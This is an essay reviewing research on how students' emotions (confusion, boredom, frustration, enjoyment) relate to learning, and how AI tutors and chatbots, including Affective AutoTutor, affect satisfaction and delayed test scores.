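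Baker and colleagues did not relate students' emotions to test scores in any of the three programs. They based their case that boredom harms learning on its link with gaming, which other studies had tied to poorer learning, and on earlier work with AutoTutor that found a negative correlation between boredom and learning. This evidence is reasonable but weaker than a direct comparison of emotions with test scores.

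### Confusion and frustration

Findings on confusion and learning are mixed. Zambrano and colleagues cite some studies that found no relation, others that found a positive one, especially when the confusion was brief, and others in which confused students did worse on exams and enrolled in college less often. In one of the positive studies, Craig and others observed 34 people using AutoTutor and noted their states every five minutes. Of the five states recorded, including sudden insight, only confusion significantly predicted how much people learned. Most studies of frustration found no relation with learning, which fits the near-zero average that Camacho-Morles and colleagues report.

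Pardos and colleagues (2013) found that the same emotion can go with higher or lower scores, depending on the kind of problem. In *Affective States and State Tests*, they ran detectors on two years of logs from ASSISTments, a free web-based maths tutor, and compared the results with the end-of-year state exam scores of 1,393 eighth-graders. Concentration went with higher scores, and so did frustration, which surprised them. Boredom and confusion went with lower scores when they occurred on the original problems, but with higher scores when they occurred during scaffolding, the step-by-step questions that ASSISTments gives after a wrong answer.

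This may be because a student who is confused by a scaffolding question is at least reading it, unlike a classmate who clicks through to the answer. A student who is bored by scaffolding may already know the steps and have made a careless slip. Whatever the explanation, a designer who looked only at the average for boredom would miss that it meant different things in two parts of the same lesson.

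### How confusion ends

D'Mello and Graesser's model could explain much of this disagreement. In the model, unresolved confusion leads to frustration and then boredom, but a student who resolves the impasse, such as an answer that contradicts what she believed, returns to concentrating. The same level of confusion may therefore occur just before a student understands the problem or just before she stops trying.

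D'Mello and Graesser (2014), in *Confusion*, add limits to the model for the size of a discrepancy and the duration of confusion. A small discrepancy goes unnoticed, and a very large one bewilders the student. Confusion that passes too quickly means the student has ignored the problem, and confusion that lasts too long risks frustration. They call the range between these limits the "zone of optimal confusion". They have not measured the limits and expect them to vary with the student and the task, so a tutor can't yet use the zone as a setting.

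They tested part of the model by having people study illustrated explanations of everyday devices and then diagnose a fault, such as a doorbell that gave a short ding and went silent. Afterwards the participants watched a video of their own faces and rated their confusion from moment to moment. Some participants' confusion rose and then fell as they partly worked out the fault, while others' rose slowly and never came down. Those whose confusion fell did significantly better on a later test of how the device worked. The result fits the model, but people who already understood machines would have found it easier both to resolve their confusion and to do well on the test.

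What students do while confused may also matter. Zambrano and colleagues used log-based detectors to find episodes of each state among 122 middle-school students playing Crystal Island, the game about a disease outbreak. Students who filled in the game's worksheet more often while confused tended to learn more (a rank correlation of 0.27), and students who wandered outdoors while frustrated tended to learn less (−0.26). But the researchers tested 175 such relations. Nineteen were significant by the usual test, when chance alone would produce between 4 and 15, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Some of the relations are probably real, but it isn't possible to tell which ones from these results.

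An earlier study of the same game, by Sabourin and Lester, had a similar result for confusion but a conflicting one for frustration. Confused students learned more if they kept working on the science, while frustrated students seemed to learn more if they took a break and explored the island. The two studies therefore support contradictory rules for how a tutor should respond to frustrated students.

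### Confusing students on purpose

Researchers have to create confusion to find out whether it helps learning. *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (D'Mello, Lehman, Pekrun and Graesser, 2014) reports two of a series of three experiments that did this. Each participant discussed short descriptions of scientific studies with two animated characters, a tutor called Dr Williams and a fellow student called Chris. Many of the studies had flaws. In one, a diet pill caused dramatic weight loss within a month, and the three of them had to decide whether the study's control group was appropriate.

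Lehman (2014) describes the four conditions in *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*. In the control condition, both characters, the tutor and Chris, gave the correct opinion. In the other three, only the tutor was correct, only Chris was correct, or both were wrong. The participant then had to give an opinion. The characters corrected all the false information before the conversation ended.

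The contradictions did confuse people, although participants were reluctant to admit it. Their confusion showed more clearly in their answers to questions asked straight after a contradiction. D'Mello and Graesser summarize the effect on learning as follows:

- When a contradiction did not confuse the participant, learning gains were the same as in the control condition.
- When it did, gains were substantially higher than in the control condition, both on multiple-choice questions and on harder tests, some of which asked participants to find flaws in very different studies.

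A further experiment used false feedback instead of disagreement. The software sometimes told participants who had answered correctly that they were wrong. These participants reported more confusion and spent longer on an explanatory text than those who got accurate feedback. They also learned more, but again only if they said the feedback had confused them.

These experiments are the best evidence that confusion can help, but they aren't conclusive. The researchers controlled who received a contradiction but not who became confused by it. People who notice that the tutor and Chris disagree are probably paying closer attention, which would improve their scores anyway. D'Mello and Graesser attribute the benefit to the thinking that confusion provokes, not to the feeling. Lehman's later experiments suggest the same, since participants learned when the software gave them a chance to stop and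 think about the concept, and their effort affected whether they resolved their confusion.

The conditions were also favourable, since the participants were in a laboratory, the confusion concerned the idea they were supposed to learn, and a correction always followed. D'Mello and Graesser warn that the results may not carry over to classrooms, and they advise against deliberately confusing students who are struggling, unmotivated or at risk of dropping out. Designers can't expect the same benefit from a tutor that confuses students with badly worded instructions.

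### Too easy, too hard or not worth doing

Designers often assume that boredom means a problem is too easy. The idea comes from psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's theory of flow, the state of complete absorption in an activity. In this theory, people experience flow when a task's difficulty matches their skill. They become bored if the task is too easy and anxious (or, in the version many education researchers use, frustrated) if it is too hard.

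San Pedro, Baker and colleagues (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of Affect and Knowledge from Student Interaction*, tested this with logs from 8,454 ASSISTments users. They ran detectors for boredom, frustration and concentration, and compared the output with a mastery estimate, which is a tutor's estimate of the probability that a student knows a given skill. The estimate goes up after a correct answer and down after a wrong one, with an allowance for lucky guesses and careless slips. Suppose it stands at 50 per cent, students who lack the skill guess correctly 20 per cent of the time, and students who have it slip 10 per cent of the time. A correct answer then raises it to

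(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

and the program adds a little more in case the student learned the skill while solving the problem.

Flow theory predicted the results poorly. Boredom was more common on material the students probably did not know, and it declined as the mastery estimate rose. Concentration rose with mastery instead of peaking in the middle. Frustration was high on the hardest material, as the theory predicts, but it was also high on the easiest. San Pedro and colleagues suggest that the bored students had given up on succeeding but had to keep working, and that students who wanted harder problems became annoyed when the software kept giving them easy ones.

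The effects were small. Average boredom differed by about 5 per cent between the least-known and best-known material. San Pedro and colleagues point out that flow theory concerns how difficult a task seems to the student, which they did not measure. The emotion detectors and the mastery estimate also used the same logs. If the boredom detector had learned to treat a run of wrong answers as a sign of boredom, it would detect more boredom on poorly known material whatever the students felt.

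Psychologist Reinhard Pekrun's control-value theory fits these results more easily. It explains a student's emotions by her judgments of how much control she has over her success and how much the task matters to her. A student can then be bored because a task is too easy, because it is far too hard, or because she sees no point in it even though the difficulty is right. Harder problems would help the student who finds the task too easy and make things worse for the one who finds it too hard, while changing the difficulty would do little for the one who sees no point in it.

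### Causes and consequences

Most of these findings are correlations between how students felt and how well they did, and performance can affect feelings. For example, a student becomes frustrated because he can't solve an equation. D'Mello and colleagues note that delight or pride may come when a student finally masters a hard problem. This delight is a sign that the student has learned, but a tutor that got the same smile by telling a joke would not have produced that learning.

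Over longer periods, emotions and achievement seem to influence each other. Pekrun and colleagues (2017), in *Achievement Emotions and Academic Performance*, followed 3,425 German students from grade 5 to grade 9. Enjoyment of maths predicted better results later, and boredom and anxiety predicted worse ones, even after the researchers controlled for intelligence and family background. Good results also predicted more enjoyment and less boredom later. This is stronger evidence than a single correlation, but it concerns students' general feelings about maths over years. It doesn't show that relieving a few seconds of boredom would raise a student's grade.

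A correlation between students' emotions and their test scores can mislead a tutor. In a study by Richey and others, which Zambrano and colleagues describe, students who were more often confused or frustrated scored lower on both immediate and delayed tests. But students were confused and frustrated more often when they studied examples containing deliberate errors, and those examples led to better test results. A tutor can choose only the lesson, so it needs the second finding, which compares lessons, rather than the first, which compares students. If its designers had relied on the first and trained it to reduce confusion, it would have learned to avoid the examples that taught more.

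### What a frown is worth

The simplest way to use emotion as a reward is to give each state a fixed weight, perhaps +1 for delight and −1 for confusion, but the same expression can precede opposite outcomes. D'Mello and Graesser report that a lowered brow with tightened eyelids is the most reliable facial sign of confusion. In *Affect-driven Learning Outcomes Prediction in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Joshi, Allessio and colleagues filmed 30 college students working on about 1,600 maths problems and sorted the clips by outcome, from solving the problem at the first attempt to giving up. Brow lowering and eyelid tightening were both comparatively strong in every group, although only 13 clips showed a student giving up. A program trained to predict the outcome from the face was right 54 per cent of the time, while always predicting "solved at the first attempt" would have been right about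 58 per cent of the time.

Suppose, with invented figures, that confusion which a student resolves adds 10 points to her score on a delayed test, and confusion she never resolves costs her 5. If p is the chance that she resolves it, the average value of her confusion is

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

For the student who forgot to multiply out her bracket and is likely to spot the mistake, p might be 0.8, which makes her frown worth 7 points. For a classmate who has never understood brackets, p might be 0.1, and the same frown is worth −3.5. A weight of −1 would make the tutor step in when the first student could have learned from her confusion, a weight of +1 would make it leave the second student stuck, and an average of the two would be wrong for both students.

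Rewarding concentration looks safer because concentration is consistently related to learning, but a tutor could still increase it by setting problems that students have already mastered. San Pedro and colleagues found that students concentrated most on material they already knew well.

The designer could instead make the weight for confusion depend on the student's mastery estimate and how long the frown has lasted, which is closer to what a good teacher does. To set those weights, the designer would have to find out which frowns led to learning, which requires the delayed tests that the emotion signal was meant to replace.

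## Do students learn most from what feels best?

Students who enjoy a lesson and feel that it taught them a lot quite often haven't learned much, so a designer who can't put a fixed value on a frown may also be misled by this broader impression. In several careful experiments, students preferred the method that taught them less, and a chatbot that hands out answers can have the same effect. But good teaching can also be pleasant, and some recent AI tools have raised both students' ratings of the experience and their test scores. Nearly all of this evidence comes from questionnaires that students filled in after a lesson, so it concerns what they said they felt, not what a camera or a log could detect.

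### Practice and memory

The psychologist Robert Bjork distinguishes performance, which is how well a student does during practice, from learning, which is the lasting change from practice. A teacher can observe only performance at the time. A student who has just watched a tutor multiply out 3(x − 2) will probably manage 4(x − 5) straight afterwards because the procedure is still fresh, but her success is weak evidence that she could do it next month.

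Robert and Elizabeth Bjork explain the gap by distinguishing two properties of a memory. Retrieval strength is how easily the memory comes to mind now, and storage strength is how well established it is. Practice raises both, but in their theory it adds most to storage strength when retrieval strength has fallen and the student has to work to remember. Conditions that slow students down and cause mistakes can therefore help them remember more later. Robert Bjork named these conditions "desirable difficulties" in 1994. They include spacing (spreading practice over several days), interleaving (mixing different kinds of problem) and retrieval practice (recalling material from memory instead of rereading it).

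The effects can be large. Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor (2007) taught college students to find the volumes of four unusual solids. Some students practised one solid at a time, while others did the same problems in mixed order. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke (2006) gave students four short periods to study a passage. One group read it in all four periods, while another read it in the first and spent the other three writing down what they could remember.

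| Method | Score during practice or minutes later | Score a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Rohrer and Taylor: one solid at a time | 89% | 20% |
| Rohrer and Taylor: mixed order | 60% | 63% |
| Roediger and Karpicke: four periods of reading | 83% | 40% |
| Roediger and Karpicke: one of reading, three of recall | 71% | 61% |

In both experiments, the method that looked better on the day was clearly worse a week later. Students who practise one type of solid at a time never have to decide which formula to use, because they keep using the same one. The test required students to choose the formula, and only the mixed group had practised doing so. Rohrer and Taylor's experiment was small, but later classroom studies of mixed practice in maths have also found benefits.

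Students tend to judge a method by how it feels during practice. Roediger and Karpicke asked students how well they expected to remember a passage, and those who had only read it were the most confident. Kornell and Bjork (2008) showed people paintings by twelve artists, grouping some artists' works together and mixing others, and then asked who had painted a set of new pictures. Mixing worked better for 78 per cent of the participants, but even after taking the test, 78 per cent said that grouping had been as good or better.

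Kirk-Johnson, Galla and Fraundorf (2019), in *Perceiving effort as poor learning*, suggest that learners avoid methods that demand mental effort because they take the effort as a sign that the method is not working. The mistake is understandable, because effort often does indicate a problem, such as a badly written explanation.

A difficulty is desirable only if the student can overcome it. The Bjorks make this point, and it matches the experiments in which researchers deliberately confused students and then always gave a correction. Asking a boy who has never understood brackets to recall the rule from memory would only waste his time.

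### Two ways to teach a physics class

Memory experiments use short tasks that students have no reason to care about. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) looked for the same effect in a real course. The study randomly assigned 149 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard to two rooms for two classes late in the term. In the first class, on static equilibrium, one room had a polished lecture and the other had active teaching. In the second, on fluids, the rooms swapped methods.

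The researchers kept the two versions as alike as they could. Students received the same handouts and problems, and the instructors did not try to persuade them that either method was better. In the lecture, the instructor explained how to solve each problem, while in the active class, students tried each problem in small groups before hearing the solution.

After each class, students rated how much they agreed with four statements: that they had enjoyed the class, that they had learned a great deal, that the instructor was effective, and that they wished all their physics courses were like this. On a twelve-question test, they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, which would move an average student to about the 68th percentile. Their feeling-of-learning ratings were 0.56 standard deviations lower. *The Dangers of Fluent Lectures*, a news article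 on the study, reports that students rated the lecture higher on all four statements.

According to The Hechinger Report, some students told the researchers in interviews that the active class felt "disjointed" and that they worried nobody would correct their errors. Deslauriers and colleagues add that a fluent lecture makes the material seem easier than it is, and that beginners know too little physics to notice what they don't understand.

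This is strong evidence about a single class, because the same students rated and were tested on both methods, but weaker evidence about lasting learning, since they took each test straight after the class. The result also doesn't hold everywhere. In a similar crossover trial, reported in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students rated the active session higher on all four questions. The researchers suggest that people with a degree and a year of medical training may be better at judging their own learning. In a small randomized study of statistics workshops by Allen and Baughman (2016), *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, the active version was associated with more knowledge and confidence but no more satisfaction.

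How the teacher runs the class may matter too. The survey study *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found that 67.5 per cent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 per cent in classes with little. Part of the gap depended on how well instructors supported the activity.

### What course evaluations reward

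Universities have collected students' opinions of teaching for decades, and some use them to decide who gets promoted. This practice is the closest education has come to a long trial of using student satisfaction as a target.

Scott Carrell and James West (2010) studied records for more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses, gives every section of a course the same exams, and makes the follow-on courses compulsory. They could therefore measure how much each professor's students learned in calculus and how well the same students did in later courses that relied on it.

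Professors whose students scored well in the first course tended to receive good evaluations, but good evaluations went with worse results in the follow-on courses. Less experienced professors tended to raise marks in their own course, while more experienced ones did more for their students' later work. Carrell and West suggest that some professors taught to the exam and others demanded a broader understanding, which students valued less at the time. Michela Braga and others (2014) similarly found that professors at Bocconi University in Milan received worse evaluations when their students did better in later courses.

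A larger body of research compares sections of one course that have different teachers but a common exam. Peter Cohen's influential 1981 review found a correlation of 0.43 between a section's average teacher rating and its average exam score, and many universities took this as proof that evaluations work. Bob Uttl, Carmela White and Daniela Wong Gonzalez (2017) re-examined those studies and added newer ones. Many of the early studies had very few sections. With only ten, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so if researchers mostly publish significant results, the published small studies will report large correlations. When Uttl and colleagues adjusted for this and for students' prior knowledge, the correlation fell to about zero.

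A correlation of zero means that evaluations are of little use for picking the better teacher, while the negative correlation in the Air Force study suggests that they can favour the worse one. Both findings can be right, because Uttl and colleagues looked at the exam in the same course, and Carrell and West found their negative relation only in the courses that followed.

### Letting students fail first

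In productive failure, a teaching method developed by the learning scientist Manu Kapur, students first try to solve a problem that depends on an idea they have not met. For example, they might have to decide which of several footballers scores most consistently before they have learned about standard deviation. They invent several measures, most of which fail in some way. Few students would rate this stage highly. The teacher then compares their attempts with the standard solution and explains what it does that theirs did not.

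Sinha and Kapur (2021) combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies of whether students learn more when they try problems before instruction or after it. Students who tried the problems first did better on average, by 0.36 standard deviations. In studies that followed Kapur's design closely, the advantage was as high as 0.58. Students gained mainly in understanding the idea and applying it to new problems, and they were no less fluent in the procedure.

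The results favoured teaching first among children in the second to fifth grades, and for general skills that do not belong to any one subject. Sinha and Kapur's correction for unpublished studies raised the estimate to 0.87, but such corrections usually lower an estimate, so I would not rely on it. *DIY productive failure*, a study of a large biology course, points out that very few researchers have compared productive failure with good active teaching, so some of its advantage may come simply from making students do more of the work.

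The failure also has to be followed by an explanation while the student is still paying attention. A tutor that stepped in at the first sign of frustration would remove the struggle that prepares students for the explanation, while one that left them to struggle would never get to the explanation.

### Answers on request

A chatbot can remove almost all the difficulty from an exercise. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested the effect in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in a journal in 2025; described by PsyPost). In four 90-minute sessions, students reviewed a maths topic, practised it, and then took an exam without help. During practice, one group had only their books and notes, a second had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version that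 was instructed to withhold the answer and gave hints its designers had prepared with teachers.

The results, in figures from the US broadcaster KQED, were as follows:

- With the ordinary chatbot, students solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the group without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower on the exam.
- With the hint-giving version, they solved 127 per cent more practice problems and scored about the same on the exam.

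Many students had used the ordinary chatbot to get answers, with little sense that this harmed their learning. Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school magazine, reports that AI users were too optimistic about how much they had learned. The hint-giving version did no measurable harm, but its large gain in practice did not carry over to the exam. A company could truthfully advertise either product with a chart of practice scores.

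Students took the exam in the same session as the practice, so this trial does not show what they remembered later. Two other studies included later tests. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 people did programming tasks with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on the tasks (0.89 out of 1, compared with 0.69) but lower on a quiz 48 hours later (0.39, compared with 0.52). *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) finds a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Since generative AI became available, students working unsupervised have finished AI-susceptible maths problems faster but remembered less in later supervised tests. That study compares periods instead of randomized groups, so other changes over the same years could explain part of the decline.

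A school experiment by Pia Kreijkes and others tested preference more directly. Students aged 14 and 15 studied passages by asking a chatbot questions, taking notes, or doing both, and took a test three days later. According to the summary in *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025), taking notes, with or without the chatbot, led to better scores than using the chatbot alone. Yet most students preferred the chatbot to taking notes and thought it more helpful.

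A Harvard experiment had a much more encouraging result. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, compared an AI tutor with the active teaching that had outperformed lectures in Deslauriers's study, which Kestin and Miller had also worked on. Each of the 194 physics students studied one topic at home with the tutor and another in an active class, and the groups switched formats between topics.

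The Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that students averaged 4.4 on the test after the lesson with the tutor and 3.6 after the class. Students also rated themselves more engaged and motivated with the tutor, but their ratings of enjoyment did not differ significantly. The researchers had written correct solutions for the tutor to follow and told it to give one step at a time and let students try first. It could also answer any question immediately and let each student set the pace, which a lecturer can't do with a full room.

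Kestin's result doesn't refute Bastani's. Kestin's team gave students a carefully prepared tutor, while Bastani's gave one of its groups a plain chatbot. Bastani's hint-giving version is the fairer comparison, and it neither harmed nor helped students. Kestin's students were also Harvard undergraduates, who are probably more willing than most teenagers to work through a hint. They were tested immediately after each lesson, so the advantage may have faded later.

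### Trials that measured both

Few experiments measure satisfaction and delayed learning in the same students, but several did so in 2026. In Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of them were allowed to use AI. These students rated their enjoyment 0.58 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 than the others, who averaged 5.22. They also scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later.

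Enjoyment and learning rose together, although the enjoyment result (p = 0.063) and the one-week result (p = 0.068) fell just short of the usual level of significance. Some students broke the rules in the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the immediate gain, but nobody did in the second. Students with AI learned more than the others but did not rate their own knowledge any higher.

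The average also covers students who used the AI in different ways. Most asked it to explain things, and they still had an advantage a week later. A handful had it write for them. Their first essays were rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone when they wrote another essay without help a week later. Contractor and Reyes did not randomize how students used the AI, and the second group is tiny, but the pattern is consistent with what Bastani and colleagues found.

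*WordCraft* (2026) tested a tool that guides learners through the keyword method of learning vocabulary, in which they link a foreign word to a familiar one that sounds similar and then imagine a scene connecting the two. Learners who used the tool were more satisfied with the memory cues they produced than the comparison groups were, and after a week they remembered more word meanings than people who had used flashcards. They also took longer, so a system that rewarded speed would have penalized the tool.

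In the largest of these trials, students learned more without a detectable rise in satisfaction. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 courses. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, such as coaches that asked questions and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce the tools at once or a term later. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.32 standard deviations. Satisfaction in course evaluations changed by −0.11 and engagement, measured mostly from records of attendance and activity, by −0.07, but neither change was distinguishable from zero.

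Student satisfaction in the same classrooms can rise or stay flat depending on the question. A university that relied on its course evaluations would have seen no reason to keep these tools. Asking students directly about the tools would have led it to the opposite conclusion, since 16 times as many said the AI had improved their experience as said it had made it worse. Those answers came only from students in classes with AI, fewer than half of whom replied.

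Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement*, found that students preferred the tutor that seemed to teach them less. They randomly assigned robotics students to one of two tutors. A Socratic tutor answered questions with questions, while the other helped students improve their requests and then gave a full response. By the third session the Socratic group was making larger gains, yet its students rated their tutor about half a standard deviation lower for helping them learn.

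I treat that gain with caution. In Brender and colleagues' model, the Socratic group rose from 0.27 standard deviations below average before the session to 0.14 above it afterwards, while the other group fell from 0.25 above to 0.06 below. The groups ended only 0.2 apart, and some of the movement may be chance differences evening out. The students' later behaviour is more interesting. When 52 of them used an unrestricted chatbot for a project, 13 of the 29 from the Socratic group mainly asked it for explanations, compared with 4 of the 23 from the other group.

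An experiment in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) shows how much learners can overestimate what they have learned. Participants worked through a maths lesson alone, with an AI tutor, with AI classmates, or with both, and then took a test without help.

| Help during the lesson | Said they had learned something | Correct answers on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 42% |
| AI classmates | 70% | 48% |
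| AI tutor | 83% | 59% |
| AI tutor and classmates | 79% | 65% |

Anyone choosing between the tutor and no help would have chosen correctly based only on whether participants felt they had learned. But the classmates raised the share who felt they had learned by 27 points and test accuracy by only about 6. Participants with both the tutor and the classmates did best on the test, yet they were slightly less likely to feel they had learned than those with the tutor alone.

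Enjoyment can also come from something unrelated to the material. In *Gamification Box* (2026), 118 people memorized syllables, and some received rewards as they worked. Those who received rewards rated the task more fun, at 3.90 out of 5 compared with 3.45. They also recalled more syllables on average, 8.24 compared with 7.61, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### Will anyone come back?

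Most of these experiments are biased towards the difficult methods because the students had agreed to take part or were sitting in a class, so hardly anyone could leave. Outside these settings, students can quit, and then even an effective method stops helping them. The main benefit of enjoyment may be that students return for the next lesson, which a test after a single lesson would miss.

Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. If a share q of learners come back after each session, the average number of sessions is

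1 + q + q² + q³ + … = 1 / (1 − q)

and the average total gain is the gain per session multiplied by that number. Suppose, with invented figures, that a demanding tutor adds 10 points per session and 60 per cent of learners return each time. A friendlier tutor adds 7 points and keeps 80 per cent, and an entertaining one adds 1 point and keeps 95 per cent.

- Demanding tutor: 10 / 0.4 = 25 points
- Friendlier tutor: 7 / 0.2 = 35 points
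- Entertaining tutor: 1 / 0.05 = 20 points

Students learn most overall from the friendlier tutor, even though they learn more per lesson from the demanding one. They learn least from the entertaining tutor, although they attend twenty of its sessions on average and a company that counted return visits would choose it. In a school where everyone attends twenty timetabled lessons, the totals would be 200 for the demanding tutor, 140 for the friendlier one and 20 for the entertaining one. The case for enjoyment is therefore much stronger for an app that people use by choice than for software in a compulsory lesson.

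Some evidence suggests that continued use matters. *One Click Away* describes a two-year randomized trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that its makers configured to coach instead of giving answers. Assigning students to it raised maths achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, but the estimated effect of a full year of active participation was 0.14. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), students preparing for the maths part of a graduate admissions test had one hour with an AI tutor. Those who sent more messages got more practice questions right, and those who got more right improved more on an unaided test the same day. Keen students may do more of everything, so this doesn't show that getting a student to send more messages would raise her score.

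More activity does not reliably mean more learning. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly varied the rules of a maths program for more than 6,000 middle-school students. One rule required three correct answers in a row before a student could move on. In the first exercise, it led students to attempt 4.6 more questions and raised the share who got three in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but alone it produced no clear gain on a test a week later. AI tutoring slowed students down, and they attempted fewer questions. Students who had both the tutoring and the three-in-a-row rule scored about three points higher on the first exercise in the delayed test, a result on the edge of statistical significance.

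The reply also depends on pleasant help making people more willing to keep working, but it may make them less willing. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as maths and reading comprehension. AI help improved people's results while they had it, but once it was removed, they did worse and were more likely to give up than people who had never had it. Liu suggests that they had come to expect immediate answers. Such people might keep returning to the AI while becoming less willing to attempt a problem without it. The argument for enjoyment requires that students who enjoy the help return more often and then do better on a delayed test, but none of these trials followed that whole sequence.

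### When ratings and learning go together

The lessons that raised both students' ratings and their test scores made the work easier without doing the thinking for them. Kestin's students felt more engaged and motivated, though they did not report more enjoyment. They could ask a question the moment it arose and did not have to keep up with a class, but they still had to attempt each step. *WordCraft* guided learners through the keyword method but left them to make the connection. Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. When ratings and learning diverged, the method students preferred had usually taken over some of the thinking, as when a fluent lecturer solves each problem for the audience or a chatbot supplies the answer.

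The two measures are also more likely to agree when students have found out what they can do alone. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had not been allowed to use AI guessed, after the second test, that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0, close to the actual 3.9. Taking a test is not always enough, since most participants in Kornell and Bjork's painting experiment still misjudged which method had worked. It may help if a teacher explains why the harder method is worthwhile. In TheScienceBreaker, the physics researchers advise teachers to "sell" active learning by telling students that their struggle is a sign of deep learning.

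The timescale also matters. Pekrun and colleagues followed German students for years and found that students did better in maths if they enjoyed it, and enjoyed it more if they did well. A student's opinion of a whole course of study, after she has used it in later work, contains information that her mood during a lesson does not.

A designer can reasonably use students' ratings to choose between two explanations that demand the same work, because the one they prefer is probably clearer. But ratings are a poor guide to whether the tutor should show the student with the bracket problem the answer or make her find it. She would probably rate being shown the answer higher, and only a later test could show which approach taught her more.

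## What happened when tutors responded to detected emotions?

Tutors that follow written rules for responding to emotions, and receive no reward for the emotions they detect, have helped some students learn, mostly those who began with little knowledge of the subject. The same responses did not help students who knew more, and sometimes slowed them down. The evidence is thin. In a 2014 review, D'Mello and colleagues thought that six case studies covered much of the existing work. Two of the more recent trials compared students' ratings or expressions but not what they had learned.

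### How Affective AutoTutor chooses its words

The ordinary AutoTutor asks a question that takes some reasoning, such as how a computer loads its operating system when someone switches it on. Students tend to answer in a few words. The tutor compares each answer with a stored list of correct points and common mistakes, then uses hints, prompts and corrections to draw out what is missing. One question takes about 100 turns of conversation.

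Affective AutoTutor adds an estimate of the learner's emotion to each turn. *A Motivationally Supportive Affect-Sensitive AutoTutor* (D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser, 2011) explains that the program makes a separate estimate from each of three channels (conversation, body movement and face). It gives a channel more weight for emotions that channel detected well in earlier tests.

For example (the figures are invented), the face channel might put confusion at 0.5 and boredom at 0.4, while the posture channel puts them at 0.3 and 0.6. If the face has weights of 0.5 for confusion and 0.3 for boredom, and posture has 0.3 and 0.6, the totals are

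- Confusion: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.34
- Boredom: 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.48

Each emotion's score then raises the totals of related emotions and lowers those of unrelated ones, so a high score for confusion adds to the total for frustration. The program acts on the emotion with the highest total. It chooses correctly between boredom, confusion, frustration and a neutral state about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for guessing.

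The tutor uses a set of written rules to choose its response based on the detected emotion, the program's confidence in that detection, the previously detected emotion, the student's performance so far, and the quality of the latest answer. If a student who has been doing well gives a weak answer and seems bored after being frustrated, the tutor may say that the topic is "getting old" and offer to help her finish it.

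In this version, the detected emotion doesn't change which hint or question the tutor gives next. An algebra tutor built this way would assure the student with the bracket problem that this material can be confusing, then show her the same hint it would show a student who looked calm.

The designers wrote two sets of remarks for the tutor. In the supportive version, the tutor blames the material or itself for the student's difficulty, never the student, while in the "shake-up" version it blames the student directly (D'Mello, Craig, Fike and colleagues, 2009). Arthur Graesser, one of the designers, gave Education Week (2009) an example of the tutor telling a frustrated student, "I thought you could handle this". The designers had hoped this approach would engage more sophisticated students, perhaps in college, but Graesser said it had not yet "panned out" in experiments.

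### Who benefited from sympathy

The supportive version did better, at least for some students. D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues (2010), in *A Time for Emoting*, compared it with the ordinary AutoTutor. They randomly assigned 84 learners to one tutor or the other for two half-hour sessions on different topics in computer literacy. The learners took tests before and after, with questions that required reasoning instead of recall. The researchers measured each learner's improvement as a share of what that learner still had to learn:

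gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A student who goes from 40 to 70 per cent has a gain of 0.5. The researchers also split the learners at the median score on the first test to see whether the tutor worked differently for those who already knew more.

| Learners | First half-hour | Second half-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Less prior knowledge | No benefit from support | Learned more with the supportive tutor (0.71 standard deviations) |
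| More prior knowledge | Learned less with the supportive tutor | No benefit from support |

The benefit in the second session was large enough to move an average student in the less knowledgeable group to about the 76th percentile of similar students with the ordinary tutor. Less knowledgeable students who used the emotion-responsive tutor also did better on related topics that it had not covered. D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser conclude that a tutor should not express sympathy until a student is struggling, and suspect that students who are coping may find compassion irritating.

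This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a small trial. Each group had only about 21 people, assuming equal group sizes, and only one of the four comparisons showed a clear benefit. The measure of gains also makes the results for knowledgeable students less reliable. Five extra percentage points on the final test add 0.08 to the gain of a student who began at 40 per cent, but 0.25 to the gain of one who began at 80. A lucky guess or careless slip therefore changes the measured gain much more for knowledgeable students, whom support seemed to harm.

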